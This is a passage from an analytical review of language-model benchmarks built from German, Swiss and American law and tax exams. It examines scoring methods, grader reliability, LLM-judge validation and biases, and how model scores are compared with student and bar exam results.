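Here θ is the candidate's ability, bₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k on the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

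Suppose a question offers no credit, half credit or full credit, with a = 1 and a difficulty of −1 for half credit and 1 for full credit. A candidate with an ability of 0 has a 73 percent chance of earning at least half credit and a 27 percent chance of earning full credit, which leaves a 46 percent chance of earning exactly half. At an ability of 1, the chance of full credit rises to 50 percent. The program estimates a candidate's ability by finding the θ that makes the actual marks most likely. Questions with a high a influence the estimate most, so the weights come from the data instead of the examiner.

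An item response model would account for differences in question difficulty and show how uncertain each estimate is. But SteuerEx covers only 17 models, so for a statement with three levels of credit, researchers would have to estimate three parameters from 17 marks. Students' marks could supply more data, but the benchmark does not include them for individual statements. The basic model also assumes that marks on different questions are unrelated once ability is known, which is doubtful for statements from the same case. It also assigns each candidate a single ability, although SteuerLLM matched DeepSeek-R1 in corporate tax and was far behind it in the fundamentals.

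There is also an objection of principle. A legal point that all models miss, or that all get right, has almost no effect on their ranking, however important it is to a client. An examiner can reflect that importance in the points, so the examiner's weights are easier to defend if the aim is to decide whether a model knows enough, rather than which model knows most.

### From points to grades

BenGER goes one step further and turns points into grades. German state law exams use a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 as the lowest passing grade. Nagl and colleagues convert the 100 raw points of each solution with a fixed table that does not rise evenly:

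| Raw points | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0 |
| 13–25 | 1 |
| 26–38 | 2 |
| 39–49 | 3 |
| 50–53 | 4 (pass) |
| 54–56 | 5 |
| 57–59 | 6 |
| 60–63 | 7 |
| 70–73 | 10 |
| 80–83 | 13 |
| 90–93 | 16 |
| 97–100 | 18 |

The four failing grades span half of the raw points, and the 15 passing grades span the other half. A candidate needs 11 to 13 more raw points to rise by one grade below the pass mark, but only three or four above it. A candidate can therefore gain ten points, from 39 to 49, and keep the same grade, while gaining another eight, to 57, raises the grade from 3 to 6.

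Averaging the grades can give a different result from averaging the points. Suppose one model earns 49 points on each of two cases, and another earns 30 and 68. Both average 49 points. The first model gets a 3 both times, but the second gets a 2 and a 9, for an average of 5.5. The less consistent model gets the higher average grade because scoring 19 points below 49 lowers its grade by only 1, while scoring 19 points above 49 raises it by 6.

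On the 15 cases written for BenGER, three models from 2026 each come first on one measure:

| Model | Average raw points | Average grade | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 9.47 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 9.60 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 8.47 | 15 |

Opus and Gemini each failed one case. Gemini's scores varied more, so its failure may have been the worse one, but the grade scale would show little of the difference. A solution with 20 raw points is 30 points short of a pass but only three grades short. The pass rate counts only whether a solution reaches 50 points, which favors GPT-5.4.

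All these gaps are well within the margins of error of five to eight raw points for these models. On the journal cases, where each model solved about 580, Gemini comes first on all three measures. The order of the models at the bottom still depends on the measure. Llama 4 is slightly ahead of Qwen3-235B on raw points, 36.1 to 35.9, but behind it on grades, 2.36 to 2.41, and on the share of cases passed.

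## How reliable the graders are

Small gaps between models, like those at the top of BenGER, mean little if another grader would have marked the same answers differently. Human graders disagree a great deal, which also limits what researchers can learn by checking LLM judges against human marks.

### How much human graders disagree

Clemens Hufeld measured how much graders disagree on German law exams in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024; roughly, "every marking, a different grade"). According to the summary by Nagl and colleagues, 23 graders scored 15 beginner-level exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18, enough to separate a fail from a 9. Only 42 percent of the grades fell within one point of the answer's mean grade.

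Nagl and colleagues had three blind reviewers grade each of 45 BenGER solutions. The highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by 5.2 points on average, which the researchers consider in line with Hufeld's average range of 6.47 points among 23 graders. But the range grows with the number of graders, because each additional grader may be the strictest or the most lenient. If grades follow a bell curve, Hufeld's range corresponds to only about three points among three graders, so the BenGER reviewers seem to have disagreed considerably more. Possible reasons are that the BenGER cases were harder and that the conversion from raw points to grades can magnify small differences.

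Researchers usually summarize agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in the marks that comes from real differences between the answers. For a single grader it is

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(graders) + V(rest))

Here V(answers) is the variance in the quality of the answers, V(graders) is the variance from some graders being stricter than others overall, and V(rest) is the variance from disagreements about particular answers. A value of 1 means that graders always give identical marks. If researchers average the marks of *k* graders, the last two terms shrink to V(graders)/k and V(rest)/k, so the average is more reliable than a single grader's marks.

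In SteuerEx, three people with a background in tax law each graded the same 20 statements. All three gave the same mark on only three statements, and their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.367. Two of them agreed moderately well, while the third agreed with neither. BenGER's pooled ICC of 0.84 is for the average of three reviewers, and the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.63. The SteuerEx figure is for a single grader and rises to about 0.63 when averaged over three, so the three SteuerEx graders together were about as reliable as one BenGER reviewer.

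That comparison is rough because, with only 20 statements, the ICC for SteuerEx could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.65. Grading a single statement also differs from grading a whole solution, where harsh and generous marks on different points partly cancel out.

*LEXAM* uses other statistics. Three lawyers, all coauthors, scored 50 model answers from 0 to 10, which took each of them about ten hours. The correlation between two lawyers averaged 0.70, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.49. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

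Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights count a four-point difference sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when one grader is consistently stricter than another. The two lawyers whose scores had the highest correlation (0.75) also had the largest average difference (2.14 points) and a kappa of only 0.45. They largely agreed on which answers were better but not on how many points to give.

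| Benchmark | What people graded | Graders per answer | Agreement between single graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteuerEx | 20 statements | 3 | ICC 0.37 |
| BenGER | 45 case solutions | 3 | ICC 0.63 |
| LEXam | 50 answers | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.49, correlation 0.70 |
| LegalScope (court cases) | 280 answers | 2 | Weighted kappa 0.56 to 0.68, depending on the dimension |

A quadratic weighted kappa is usually close to the ICC of a single grader, so LEXam's 0.49 is more comparable to the other figures than its 0.70. Even with that figure, the table does not show which graders were the most careful, because agreement statistics also depend on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose graders' marks for the same answer have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 15 points, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. If the answers' standard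 deviation is only 9 points, the ICC falls to 81 / (81 + 100), or 0.45, although the graders are just as consistent.

Something similar may have happened in BenGER, where the ICC for a single reviewer was 0.71 for solutions people wrote unaided and 0.69 for solutions by language models, but only 0.46 for solutions people wrote with a model's help. That help may have brought weak solutions closer to strong ones, leaving reviewers smaller differences to detect. LEXam's sample, by contrast, deliberately included answers from weak models, which makes agreement easier.

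SciEx has no comparable figure because each answer received only one expert score. Nobody knows how far a colleague's marks would have differed from the lecturer's.

### Comparing an LLM judge with people

The most common check is to correlate the judge's marks with the average of several human marks. Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because the human average contains errors. The expected maximum is the square root of the reliability of the human average, which for BenGER is √0.84, or about 0.92.

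The correlation of 0.76 for BenGER's main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, comes from the 30 human-written solutions. On the 15 model-written ones, it was only 0.64. The judge's marks differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points out of 100 on the human-written solutions and by 13.1 on the model-written ones. On the human-written solutions, its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. If half of those solutions passed, chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so this kappa would mean that the judge and the reviewers agreed on 80 percent of them.

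Wind and colleagues compared 59 of their judge's statement-level marks with averaged human marks and found a Kendall's tau of 0.718 (95 percent interval 0.599 to 0.820). Tau is calculated from the order of every possible pair of marks. Ignoring ties, 0.718 means that the judge and the human graders ordered about 86 percent of the pairs the same way.

The tau of 0.718 is surprisingly high. For bell-shaped data, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.90, but a reliability of 0.63 for three graders should limit the correlation to about 0.80. The conversion is only approximate, because marks for single statements are not bell-shaped. The human graders may also have been more consistent than the ICC from 20 statements suggests.

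Tau was similar for answers from four models, between 0.730 and 0.756. Wind and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge, GPT-4o, does not favor a particular kind of model, but tau depends only on the order of the marks. If GPT-4o had given every answer by its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, an extra half point, the tau for that model would have stayed the same. Detecting favoritism requires comparing the average difference between the judge's marks and the human marks for each model.

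### The alternative annotator test

A correlation does not say whether the judge is good enough to replace a person. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a test for this in 2025, the alternative annotator test, and both LEXam and BenGER use it. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one of the human graders.
2. For each answer this person graded, compare two distances: from the person's mark to the average of the remaining graders, and from the judge's mark to the same average. If the others gave 6 and 8, the left-out grader 4 and the judge 6, the judge wins, because 6 is closer to 7 than 4 is.
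3. Count how often each of them came closer, and test whether the judge did well enough for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Researchers can allow a tolerance, written ε, because a judge is cheaper than a person. With ε = 0.15, the judge may come closer less often than the person, as long as the gap is below 15 percentage points.
4. Repeat this for every grader, with a correction for running several tests.
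5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of graders against whom the judge succeeded. A judge passes at 0.5 or more.

LEXam's combined judge passed easily, with a winning rate of 1.00 even with no tolerance. It came closer than the first lawyer on 36 of the 50 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37.

This result may overstate how reliable the judge is. The team tried twelve judges and combinations of judges on the same 50 answers and chose the cheapest that beat all three lawyers without any tolerance, so some of its success may be luck that would not carry over to new answers. The lawyers had also seen the judge's grading prompt, and examiners who had not seen it might agree with the judge less.

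A judge can also come close to an average without reading the answers. *LEXAM* reports results for a "judge" that gives every answer the same score. Such a judge fails the test, but with a constant score of 3 or 4 out of 10, it comes at least as close as the left-out lawyer in 50.7 percent of comparisons. Results for judges that did read the answers should be compared with this figure rather than with zero. Qwen3-32B reached 52.7 percent, DeepSeek-V3 57.3 percent, and the combined judge 71.3 percent.

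The winning rate can also depend so much on the tolerance that it means little unless the tolerance is stated. Taking the lowest score from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B gave a winning rate of 0.00 with no tolerance and 1.00 with a tolerance of 0.15.

BenGER's results are more mixed. Nagl and colleagues tested six judges against five blind reviewers, with a tolerance of 0.15. They also ran a version that measures every distance from the grade given by the person who wrote the case, with a tolerance of 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rates were the same in both versions:

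| Solutions | Number | Against the blind reviewers | Against the case writer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model-written | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A winning rate of 0.60 means success against three of the five reviewers, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by 0.20. Each reviewer had graded only 14 to 21 of the human-written solutions, although Calderon recommends 50 to 100. The 95 percent interval for the winning rate is therefore very wide. Its upper end is 0.95, and its lower end is given as 0.15 in one place in the paper and 0.20 in another. Nagl and colleagues call the result a promising direction and do not treat it as established.

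The winning rate of zero on model-written solutions also calls for caution, because each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of them. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was also tested as a judge, came at least as close as one reviewer on eight of nine solutions, which counted as a success, and at least as close as another on seven of nine, which did not. With so few solutions, a judge could be as good as the reviewers and still have a winning rate of zero.

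Still, sample size does not fully explain GPT-5.4-mini's result. It came at least as close as the left-out reviewer in 62 percent of comparisons on human-written solutions but only 41 percent on model-written ones, and against one reviewer it did so in just one of eleven comparisons. This is a serious weakness because the benchmark's main purpose is to rank language models, so almost everything the judge grades is model-written.

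### How averages hide errors

GPT-5.4-mini's marks for the model-written solutions averaged only half a point below the reviewers'. But the differences for individual solutions had a standard deviation of 16 points, so large errors in both directions canceled out in the average.

Averaging a model's marks also shrinks such errors if they are independent. An error of 16 points per solution becomes about four points over 15 cases (16 / √15) and 0.7 over 581 cases. A judge can therefore rank models fairly well and still be unsuitable for grading a student. Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as a preference for one model's style.

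Adding up the marks for an exam's questions has the same effect. Dinh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.948 between LLM and expert grading in SciEx for their best setting. They analyze grades for both whole exams and single questions, and a correlation means something very different at each level. Suppose a judge's marks correlate at 0.7 with the lecturer's on single questions, its errors are independent, and half of the real variation in the marks comes from some examinees being better overall. For exams with 15 questions, the correlation between the total scores would then be about 0.94. The judge would be no better at grading any single question, but its errors would mostly cancel out in the total.

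Han and colleagues report both levels for LegalScope. Independent reviewers graded 2,240 exam answers, and two practicing lawyers graded 280 answers to the court-case prompts.

| Correlation between judge and people | Single answers | Averages per model |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 0.910 | 0.948 |
| Court-case answers | 0.312 | 0.703 |

For court cases, the judge's averages per model correlated with the lawyers' at 0.703, but the judge and the lawyers often disagreed about single answers. Disagreement between the two lawyers explains only part of this, because their averages correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.841.

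The two halves of the benchmark also contrast sharply, even though the same judge graded both. Some exam items kept their answer options, and graders can easily agree on whether a model chose D, whereas opposing a court's decision has no comparable fixed answer. The court-case comparison also has a technical problem, because the researchers revised the rubric for one of its three dimensions, constraint extraction, and had the judge regrade it but kept the lawyers' old marks.

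A correlation of 0.910 on exam answers is therefore not evidence that the same judge can assess legal arguments in general. The 0.312 figure is also imprecise, because the 280 answers cover only ten prompts.

### Lenient judges

LLM judges differ in strictness, as people do. The table shows how far above or below the human reviewers each of the six judges in BenGER scored on average, and what share of all the models' solutions to the 15 new cases each judge would have passed.

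| Judge | Human-written solutions | Model-written solutions | Models' pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 62% |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 74% |

A judge's leniency hardly affects how the twelve models rank. Rankings under the other judges correlated with the ranking under GPT-5.4-mini at 0.92 to 0.97. But leniency does affect the pass rate, which for the same solutions was 58 percent with one judge and 88 percent with another. Subtracting each judge's average error narrows the range to between 46 and 62 percent.

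Relative to the reviewers' scores, five of the six judges also graded model-written solutions more generously than human-written ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the difference was 11 points. The samples are small (15 and about 30 solutions), but such a bias would make models look better compared with people, and applying the same correction to every score would not remove it.

Repeating the grading shows whether a judge is consistent, which is easier to achieve than accuracy because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is still consistent. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same BenGER solutions three times, its marks varied with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The three reviewers' marks for a solution were on average 23.9 points apart, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 14. LegalScope's judge, GPT-5.5, graded 200 court-case answers five times and gave the same mark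 each time for 45 to 68 percent of them, depending on the dimension.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge model may favor its own answers or those of related models, for example because their style is familiar. Hiding the models' names does not rule this out.

Nagl and colleagues argue that any such effect in BenGER is limited, partly because the ranking stays nearly the same under judges from different companies. But a rank correlation over twelve models can miss a bias that benefits only one of them. GPT-5.4-mini was both the main judge and one of the models it graded. It scored its own solutions 0.3 points below those of Sonnet 4.6, while the other five judges scored them 12 to 25 points below. It also scored its own solutions 2.5 points above those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the other judges all scored them 5 to 11 points below.

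This looks like self-preference. A bias against long answers could also explain the narrower gap to Sonnet, whose solutions were about twice as long as GPT-5.4-mini's. But GPT-5.4-mini's grading also narrowed the gap to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose solutions were about as short as its own. The effect on the ranking is small, since GPT-5.4-mini came sixth under its own grading and seventh or eighth under the other judges. With only 15 cases, the size of the bias is uncertain.

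*LEXAM* also finds signs of self-preference in two of its three judges. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers an average of 56.7, while GPT-4o gave them 45.6 and DeepSeek-V3 44.9. But Qwen3-32B was generous to most models, giving the highest of the three scores to 31 of the 36. A fairer comparison is with the seven other models that GPT-4o scored similarly, between 43 and 50. Qwen3-32B scored these about 7 points higher than GPT-4o did on average, and its own answers 11 points higher. The extra four points or so could be self-preference, though Qwen3-32B was almost equally generous to Phi-4, an unrelated model.

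In LegalScope, the judge, GPT-5.5, ranked two versions of itself first and second on the court cases. The two lawyers, who graded answers to only ten of the 276 prompts, placed the same versions ninth and seventh. On the 280 answers that both the judge and the lawyers graded, the judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini 15 points more than the lawyers did, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about 12 points less. These results could reflect self-preference, or the judge giving more weight than the lawyers to staying within the given facts, a criterion on which both GPT-5.5 versions scored almost 99 out of 100. Han and colleagues conclude that an independent evaluator and more double grading are needed before such scores can replace expert review.

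### Remedies and their limits

Using several judges from different companies keeps one model's preferences from deciding the result. LEXam takes the lowest of three scores, which also corrects for leniency. GPT-4o, used alone, scored the 50 answers 1.19 points out of ten higher than the lawyers did.

Taking the lowest score works because the judges on the panel tend to be too generous. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly stricter than the lawyers, by 0.39 and 0.33 points, so taking the lowest of their scores would probably make the grading too harsh. A model's LEXam score also depends partly on how much the judges disagree about its answers, because disagreement lowers the lowest score. GPT-5, from 2025, averaged between 76 and 78 with each of the three judges, but 70.2 when only the lowest score for each answer counted, because the judges did not mark down the same answers.

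Reference solutions help judges that could not solve the question, because comparing two texts is easier than writing a correct answer. Dinh and colleagues also gave their judges example answers marked by the expert. The most relevant examples were other answers to the same question. Examples from other questions on the same exam, or from another exam, were less relevant but easier to obtain.

Nagl and colleagues used the 45 solutions to check whether GPT-5.4-mini was too generous to answers that used the same words as the reference solution. It gave solutions that shared many words with the reference fewer points than the human reviewers did. It disagreed with the reviewers mostly about presentation and about results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. To grade such results, a judge needs legal knowledge of its own.

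This is why it matters that many judges are weaker than the models they grade. On LEXam's 50 answers, models that did better on the exam were mostly also better judges:

| Model (release) | Score on LEXam's open questions | Came at least as close as the left-out lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 40.0 | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 52.5 | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 55.9 | 70.0% |
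| GPT-4o (2024) | 56.9 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 67.4 | 76.0% |

Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the scores in the middle column come from the panel itself. But LEXam's three judges include the two weakest models in the table, and the panel graded GPT-5, which outscored all three judges. A stronger judge costs more, and a benchmark that changes its judge has to regrade every earlier answer to keep the scores comparable.

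Judges may also be less reliable in some languages. GPT-4o's marks correlated with the lawyers' average at 0.92 for English answers and 0.76 for German ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest gap of the four judges compared, at 0.88 for English and 0.84 for German. *LEXAM* found no statistically significant effect of language on the difference between the judges' and the lawyers' scores, but the sample contained only 13 English answers.

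### A newer model with a lower score

Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview, from late 2025, scored 55.4 on LEXam's open questions, 12 points less than its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three judges agreed on the direction:

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.7 | 63.9 |
| Lowest score for each answer | 67.4 | 55.4 |

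*LEXAM* does not explain the drop. The newer model's knowledge of Swiss law may be weaker. Its answers may be shorter and leave out details in the professors' solutions, or they may contain correct arguments that the older judges do not mark as correct. The model may also have failed to give usable answers to some questions.

With GPT-4o as the grader, the published standard error is 0.67 for the newer model and 0.35 for the older one. For 2,541 questions, these correspond to standard deviations of about 34 and 18 points, so the newer model's scores vary almost twice as much. If 26 percent of its answers failed and earned ten points each, and the rest were as good as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its average would be 63 and its standard deviation 35, very close to the actual figures. A model that was slightly worse on every question would have a lower average without such a large spread.

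Individual answers could fail for several reasons. A model that reasons at length might reach LEXam's limit of 8,192 tokens before it finishes. In BenGER, the related Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a limit of 8,000 tokens on two of 15 cases. A technical fault or a refusal would produce the same pattern, as would a model that too readily followed the prompt's instruction to report a lack of relevant information.

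The spread does not show which of these happened, and weaker judges or weaker legal knowledge may have contributed. Counting the unfinished and empty answers would test the first group of explanations directly, and rerunning the questions with a higher cap would show how many points were lost to the current one. If the gap remained, lawyers could grade a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

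## How model scores are compared with student results

A model's score of 39 percent on a tax exam could be good or poor, depending on how students did. The comparison is useful only if the model and the students took the exam under similar conditions.

### What a fair comparison needs

The model and the students should answer the same questions, with the same aids, in the same time. Time matters a great deal in law because, as Sag explains in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, professors spread out the grades by including more issues than anyone can address in the time allowed. Models write too quickly to face this pressure. In BenGER, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 (2026) took less than two minutes on average to write a solution of about 2,400 words to cases that people had two hours to solve.

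The same grader should mark the model's and the students' answers, ideally without knowing who wrote them, because graders differ so much in strictness. Both percentages should be calculated from the same total number of points. Readers also need to know who the students were, because a score that is excellent among beginners can be mediocre among people about to enter the profession.

None of the three benchmarks with human results meets all these conditions:

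| | SteuerEx | SciEx | BenGER's 15 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Students also answered questions with figures or forms that models never saw | Same questions, but four of seven models got no images | Same cases, but people could skip some |
| Aids and preparation | Students probably had statutes, models had none | Students had studied the course material, models had not | People could search databases and the internet, models could not |
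| Time limit | Students only | Students only | People only |
| Grader | Examiners for students, GPT-4o for models | Lecturers for both | The same LLM judge for both |
| Human group | 1,023 exam results from Erlangen | Karlsruhe students, as averages | 33 participants, from laypeople to legal trainees |

LEXam has no student baseline, so its scores can be used to rank models but not to compare them with students in Zurich.

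### Tax students in Erlangen

Wind and colleagues compared their model SteuerLLM with anonymized student results in each area of tax law. The student averages were between 54 and 63 percent, and SteuerLLM scored lower in every area.

| Category | Students | Lowest student | Average student | SteuerLLM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of tax law | 431 | 9.6% | 56.9% | 49.2% |
| Corporate tax | 419 | 0.8% | 56.9% | 36.2% |
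| Income tax | 59 | 25.8% | 63.3% | 22.4% |
| Value-added tax | 53 | 17.6% | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Fiscal code | 45 | 10.4% | 54.2% | 13.4% |
| Partnerships | 16 | 46.2% | 60.2% | 23.5% |

In Wind and colleagues' category results, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 62 percent on the fundamentals, five points above the students. This is an exception to their statement that the student averages exceed the scores of all the models they tested. The 62 percent is one of the simulated averages, which tend to be too low, so DeepSeek-R1's real lead may have been larger.

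SteuerLLM also beat the weakest student in four of the six categories, but this means little because the lowest result in a group tends to fall as the group grows. A large group is more likely to include someone who handed in an almost empty paper. The lowest result was under 1 percent among the 419 corporate tax students and 46 percent among the 16 who took the partnerships exam.

The student percentages needed an adjustment because students earned some of their points on questions with figures, tables or forms, which SteuerEx leaves out. On the summer 2023 corporate tax exam, the best student earned 62 points, which would be 135 percent of the 46 points that remain in the benchmark. In such cases, Wind and colleagues set the full mark to the SteuerEx maximum or the best student's score, whichever was higher, so the full mark for this exam is 62 points.

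This avoids absurd percentages but tends to overstate the students' results. If the complete exam was worth 80 points, a student with 40 points earned 50 percent, but dividing by 62 gives 65 percent. The models' scores are not raised in this way, and they stay at zero on the missing questions.

The adjustment is too small to explain most of the gaps. In income tax, the students' average would fall to SteuerLLM's level only if the complete exams were worth almost three times the total used. In the fundamentals, though, 16 percent more points would be enough, so the students' lead there is much less certain.

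The difference in graders is harder to assess. Examiners marked the students, while GPT-4o marked the models with no stated rule for defensible answers or consequential errors. If the examiners were more forgiving, part of the students' lead comes from the grading. Wind and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for reasons like this. If the examiners also marked a few dozen model answers, or GPT-4o marked a few dozen student scripts, the results would show how much the choice of grader affects the scores.

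### Computer science students in Karlsruhe

Model and student scores are more comparable in SciEx because lecturers marked both. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, averaged 59.4 percent over the exams, compared with 45.3 percent for the students.

| Examinee | Share of points | German grade (1.0 is best, 4.0 is the lowest pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 59.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4V (preview version) | 58.2% | 2.5 |
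| Student average | 45.3% | 3.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 35.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 32.8% | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 4.2 |
| Llava | 21.5% | 4.3 |

Claude lost many points, and Dinh and colleagues call its result far from perfect, but it still got a good grade. GPT-3.5 passed with a third of the points. The lecturers had set the conversion from points to grades partly by how well the students did overall, and nobody expected students to come near 100 percent. A percentage without the student average would therefore have made the models look much weaker than they were.

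The lecturers did not know which model had written an answer, but they could tell that a model had written it, because most students wrote by hand, while the models' answers were typed and often longer, and sometimes repeated the question. A lecturer might have read a model's answer more suspiciously, expecting it to bluff, or marked it generously because the prose was fluent. Bias could explain Claude's whole lead only if the lecturers gave it almost a third more points than they gave students for equally good work. That seems unlikely among people who mark such exams regularly, but a smaller bias could have changed the order of Mixtral and the students, who were only four points apart.

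Students had attended the course and studied its material, while the models had not. The lecturers noticed that models lacked this context in human-computer interaction, where many theoretical and open-ended questions depended on it. In other subjects, such as computer vision, the models already had knowledge that students had to learn from the lectures. On English questions, every model except GPT-3.5 beat the student average, but on German questions the models' leads shrank or disappeared. Some questions have no student average, so the overall averages of models and students may not cover exactly the same questions.

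### Timed cases with and without AI

Nagl and colleagues collected their human solutions at an event they called the Benchathon. The 33 participants were 14 law students, seven graduates, seven *Referendare* (trainees who have passed the first state exam) and five people without legal training. They worked on the 15 new BenGER cases, with two hours for each. For each case, each participant was randomly assigned to work either without AI or with any language models they liked. In both conditions, participants could use statutes, legal databases, literature and the internet.

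GPT-5.4-mini graded all the solutions.

| Who solved the cases | Solutions | Average points | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 65 | 50.0 | 52% |
| People with AI | 155 | 65.7 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 15 | 66.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 15 | 68.3 | 93% |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 15 | 69.3 | 93% |

Seven of the twelve models scored higher than people working without AI. The leading models did so without looking anything up, even though the people could search for the law.

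Human reviewers confirmed the two human averages quite closely, giving 15 solutions from each group an average of 50.7 points without AI and 65.4 with it. They graded only five solutions by the three leading models, and these averaged about 68, close to the judge's figures. Five solutions are too few to show how good the models are, but their scores give no sign that the judge inflated the top results.

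The human average combines trainees close to full qualification with people who had never studied law, and all of them wrote for a research event instead of a grade, so it is not a typical student result. Candidates who had spent a year preparing for the state exam might average well above 50.

Nagl and colleagues conclude that the 15.7-point gap between people with AI and people without it understates how much AI helps, because the group without AI was more expert on average. Participants could skip cases, and the less experienced ones skipped more often when they had to work without AI. Laypeople submitted 28 of the 156 entries with AI but only five of the 72 without it. These counts include eight entries that the researchers later removed because they had no text.

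Their other figures do not clearly support this. Among the 23 people who submitted solutions under both conditions, the gap was 13.1 points, smaller than in the whole sample. These 23 may have gained less because they were more experienced, but that is a guess. Under blind human grading, the gap was 13.6 points, with a wide 95 percent interval (−1.2 to 29.5) because only 30 solutions were available. AI very probably helped, but how much is unclear from this study.

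People with AI did no better than the best models did alone. They averaged 65.7, compared with 65.8 for the four flagship models, which include Sonnet 4.6. A statistical test ruled out a true difference of more than five points in either direction. The people may still have contributed something, because nobody recorded which models they used, and someone who improved a weaker model's work could get the same score as a stronger model working alone.

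### One bar exam score, four percentiles

Model scores are often compared with student results using a percentile, the share of candidates who scored lower. A percentile depends on the comparison group as much as on the score, and the best-known example is GPT-4's bar exam result.

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 on a simulated version, with 158 points for the multiple-choice half and 140 for the writing. In March 2023, OpenAI placed this result around the top 10 percent of test takers.

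The organization that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a matching figure in a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2023, 62 percent of first-time candidates passed, compared with 35 percent of repeaters.

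Martínez calculated where the same score would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6 points, twice the average first-timer's multiple-choice score, and worked out its standard deviation from the pass rate in New York:

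σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a bell curve contains the observed share of failures. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

The last row of the table comes from subtraction. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 scored below GPT-4, and about 31 of those scored below 270, the most common pass mark. That leaves 31 people below GPT-4 among the 69 who passed, or 45 percent. The 48th percentile given in the paper's abstract is for a score of 300. The 15th percentile for writing is a rougher estimate, because Martínez had to assume that everyone with fewer than 135 points on that half failed the whole exam, though a strong multiple-choice result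 can make up for weak essays.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's lower percentile. A score near 298 is close to the 90th percentile on the February chart, so the dispute is mainly about which test takers the model should be compared with. The February group is a poor basis for a general claim about lawyers or law graduates because it consists mostly of people who failed a few months earlier.

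Martínez also doubts the essay score. Official graders receive training, work from detailed guidelines for each question, and practice on 30 essays until their marks agree. The researchers who graded GPT-4 were lawyers, but they compared its essays with sample answers from Maryland that the state's examiners describe only as successful, without giving their scores. They also knew at first that they were grading a model, although they later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers. An error of a few points in the essay score would change every percentile for the whole exam.

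When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 75.7 percent in the original study. However, its score depended on the instructions. With only a plain request to answer the question, it got 70.9 percent right, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5 percent, enough for the 87th percentile, a gain of 23 percentile points that students cannot get by having their instructions reworded.

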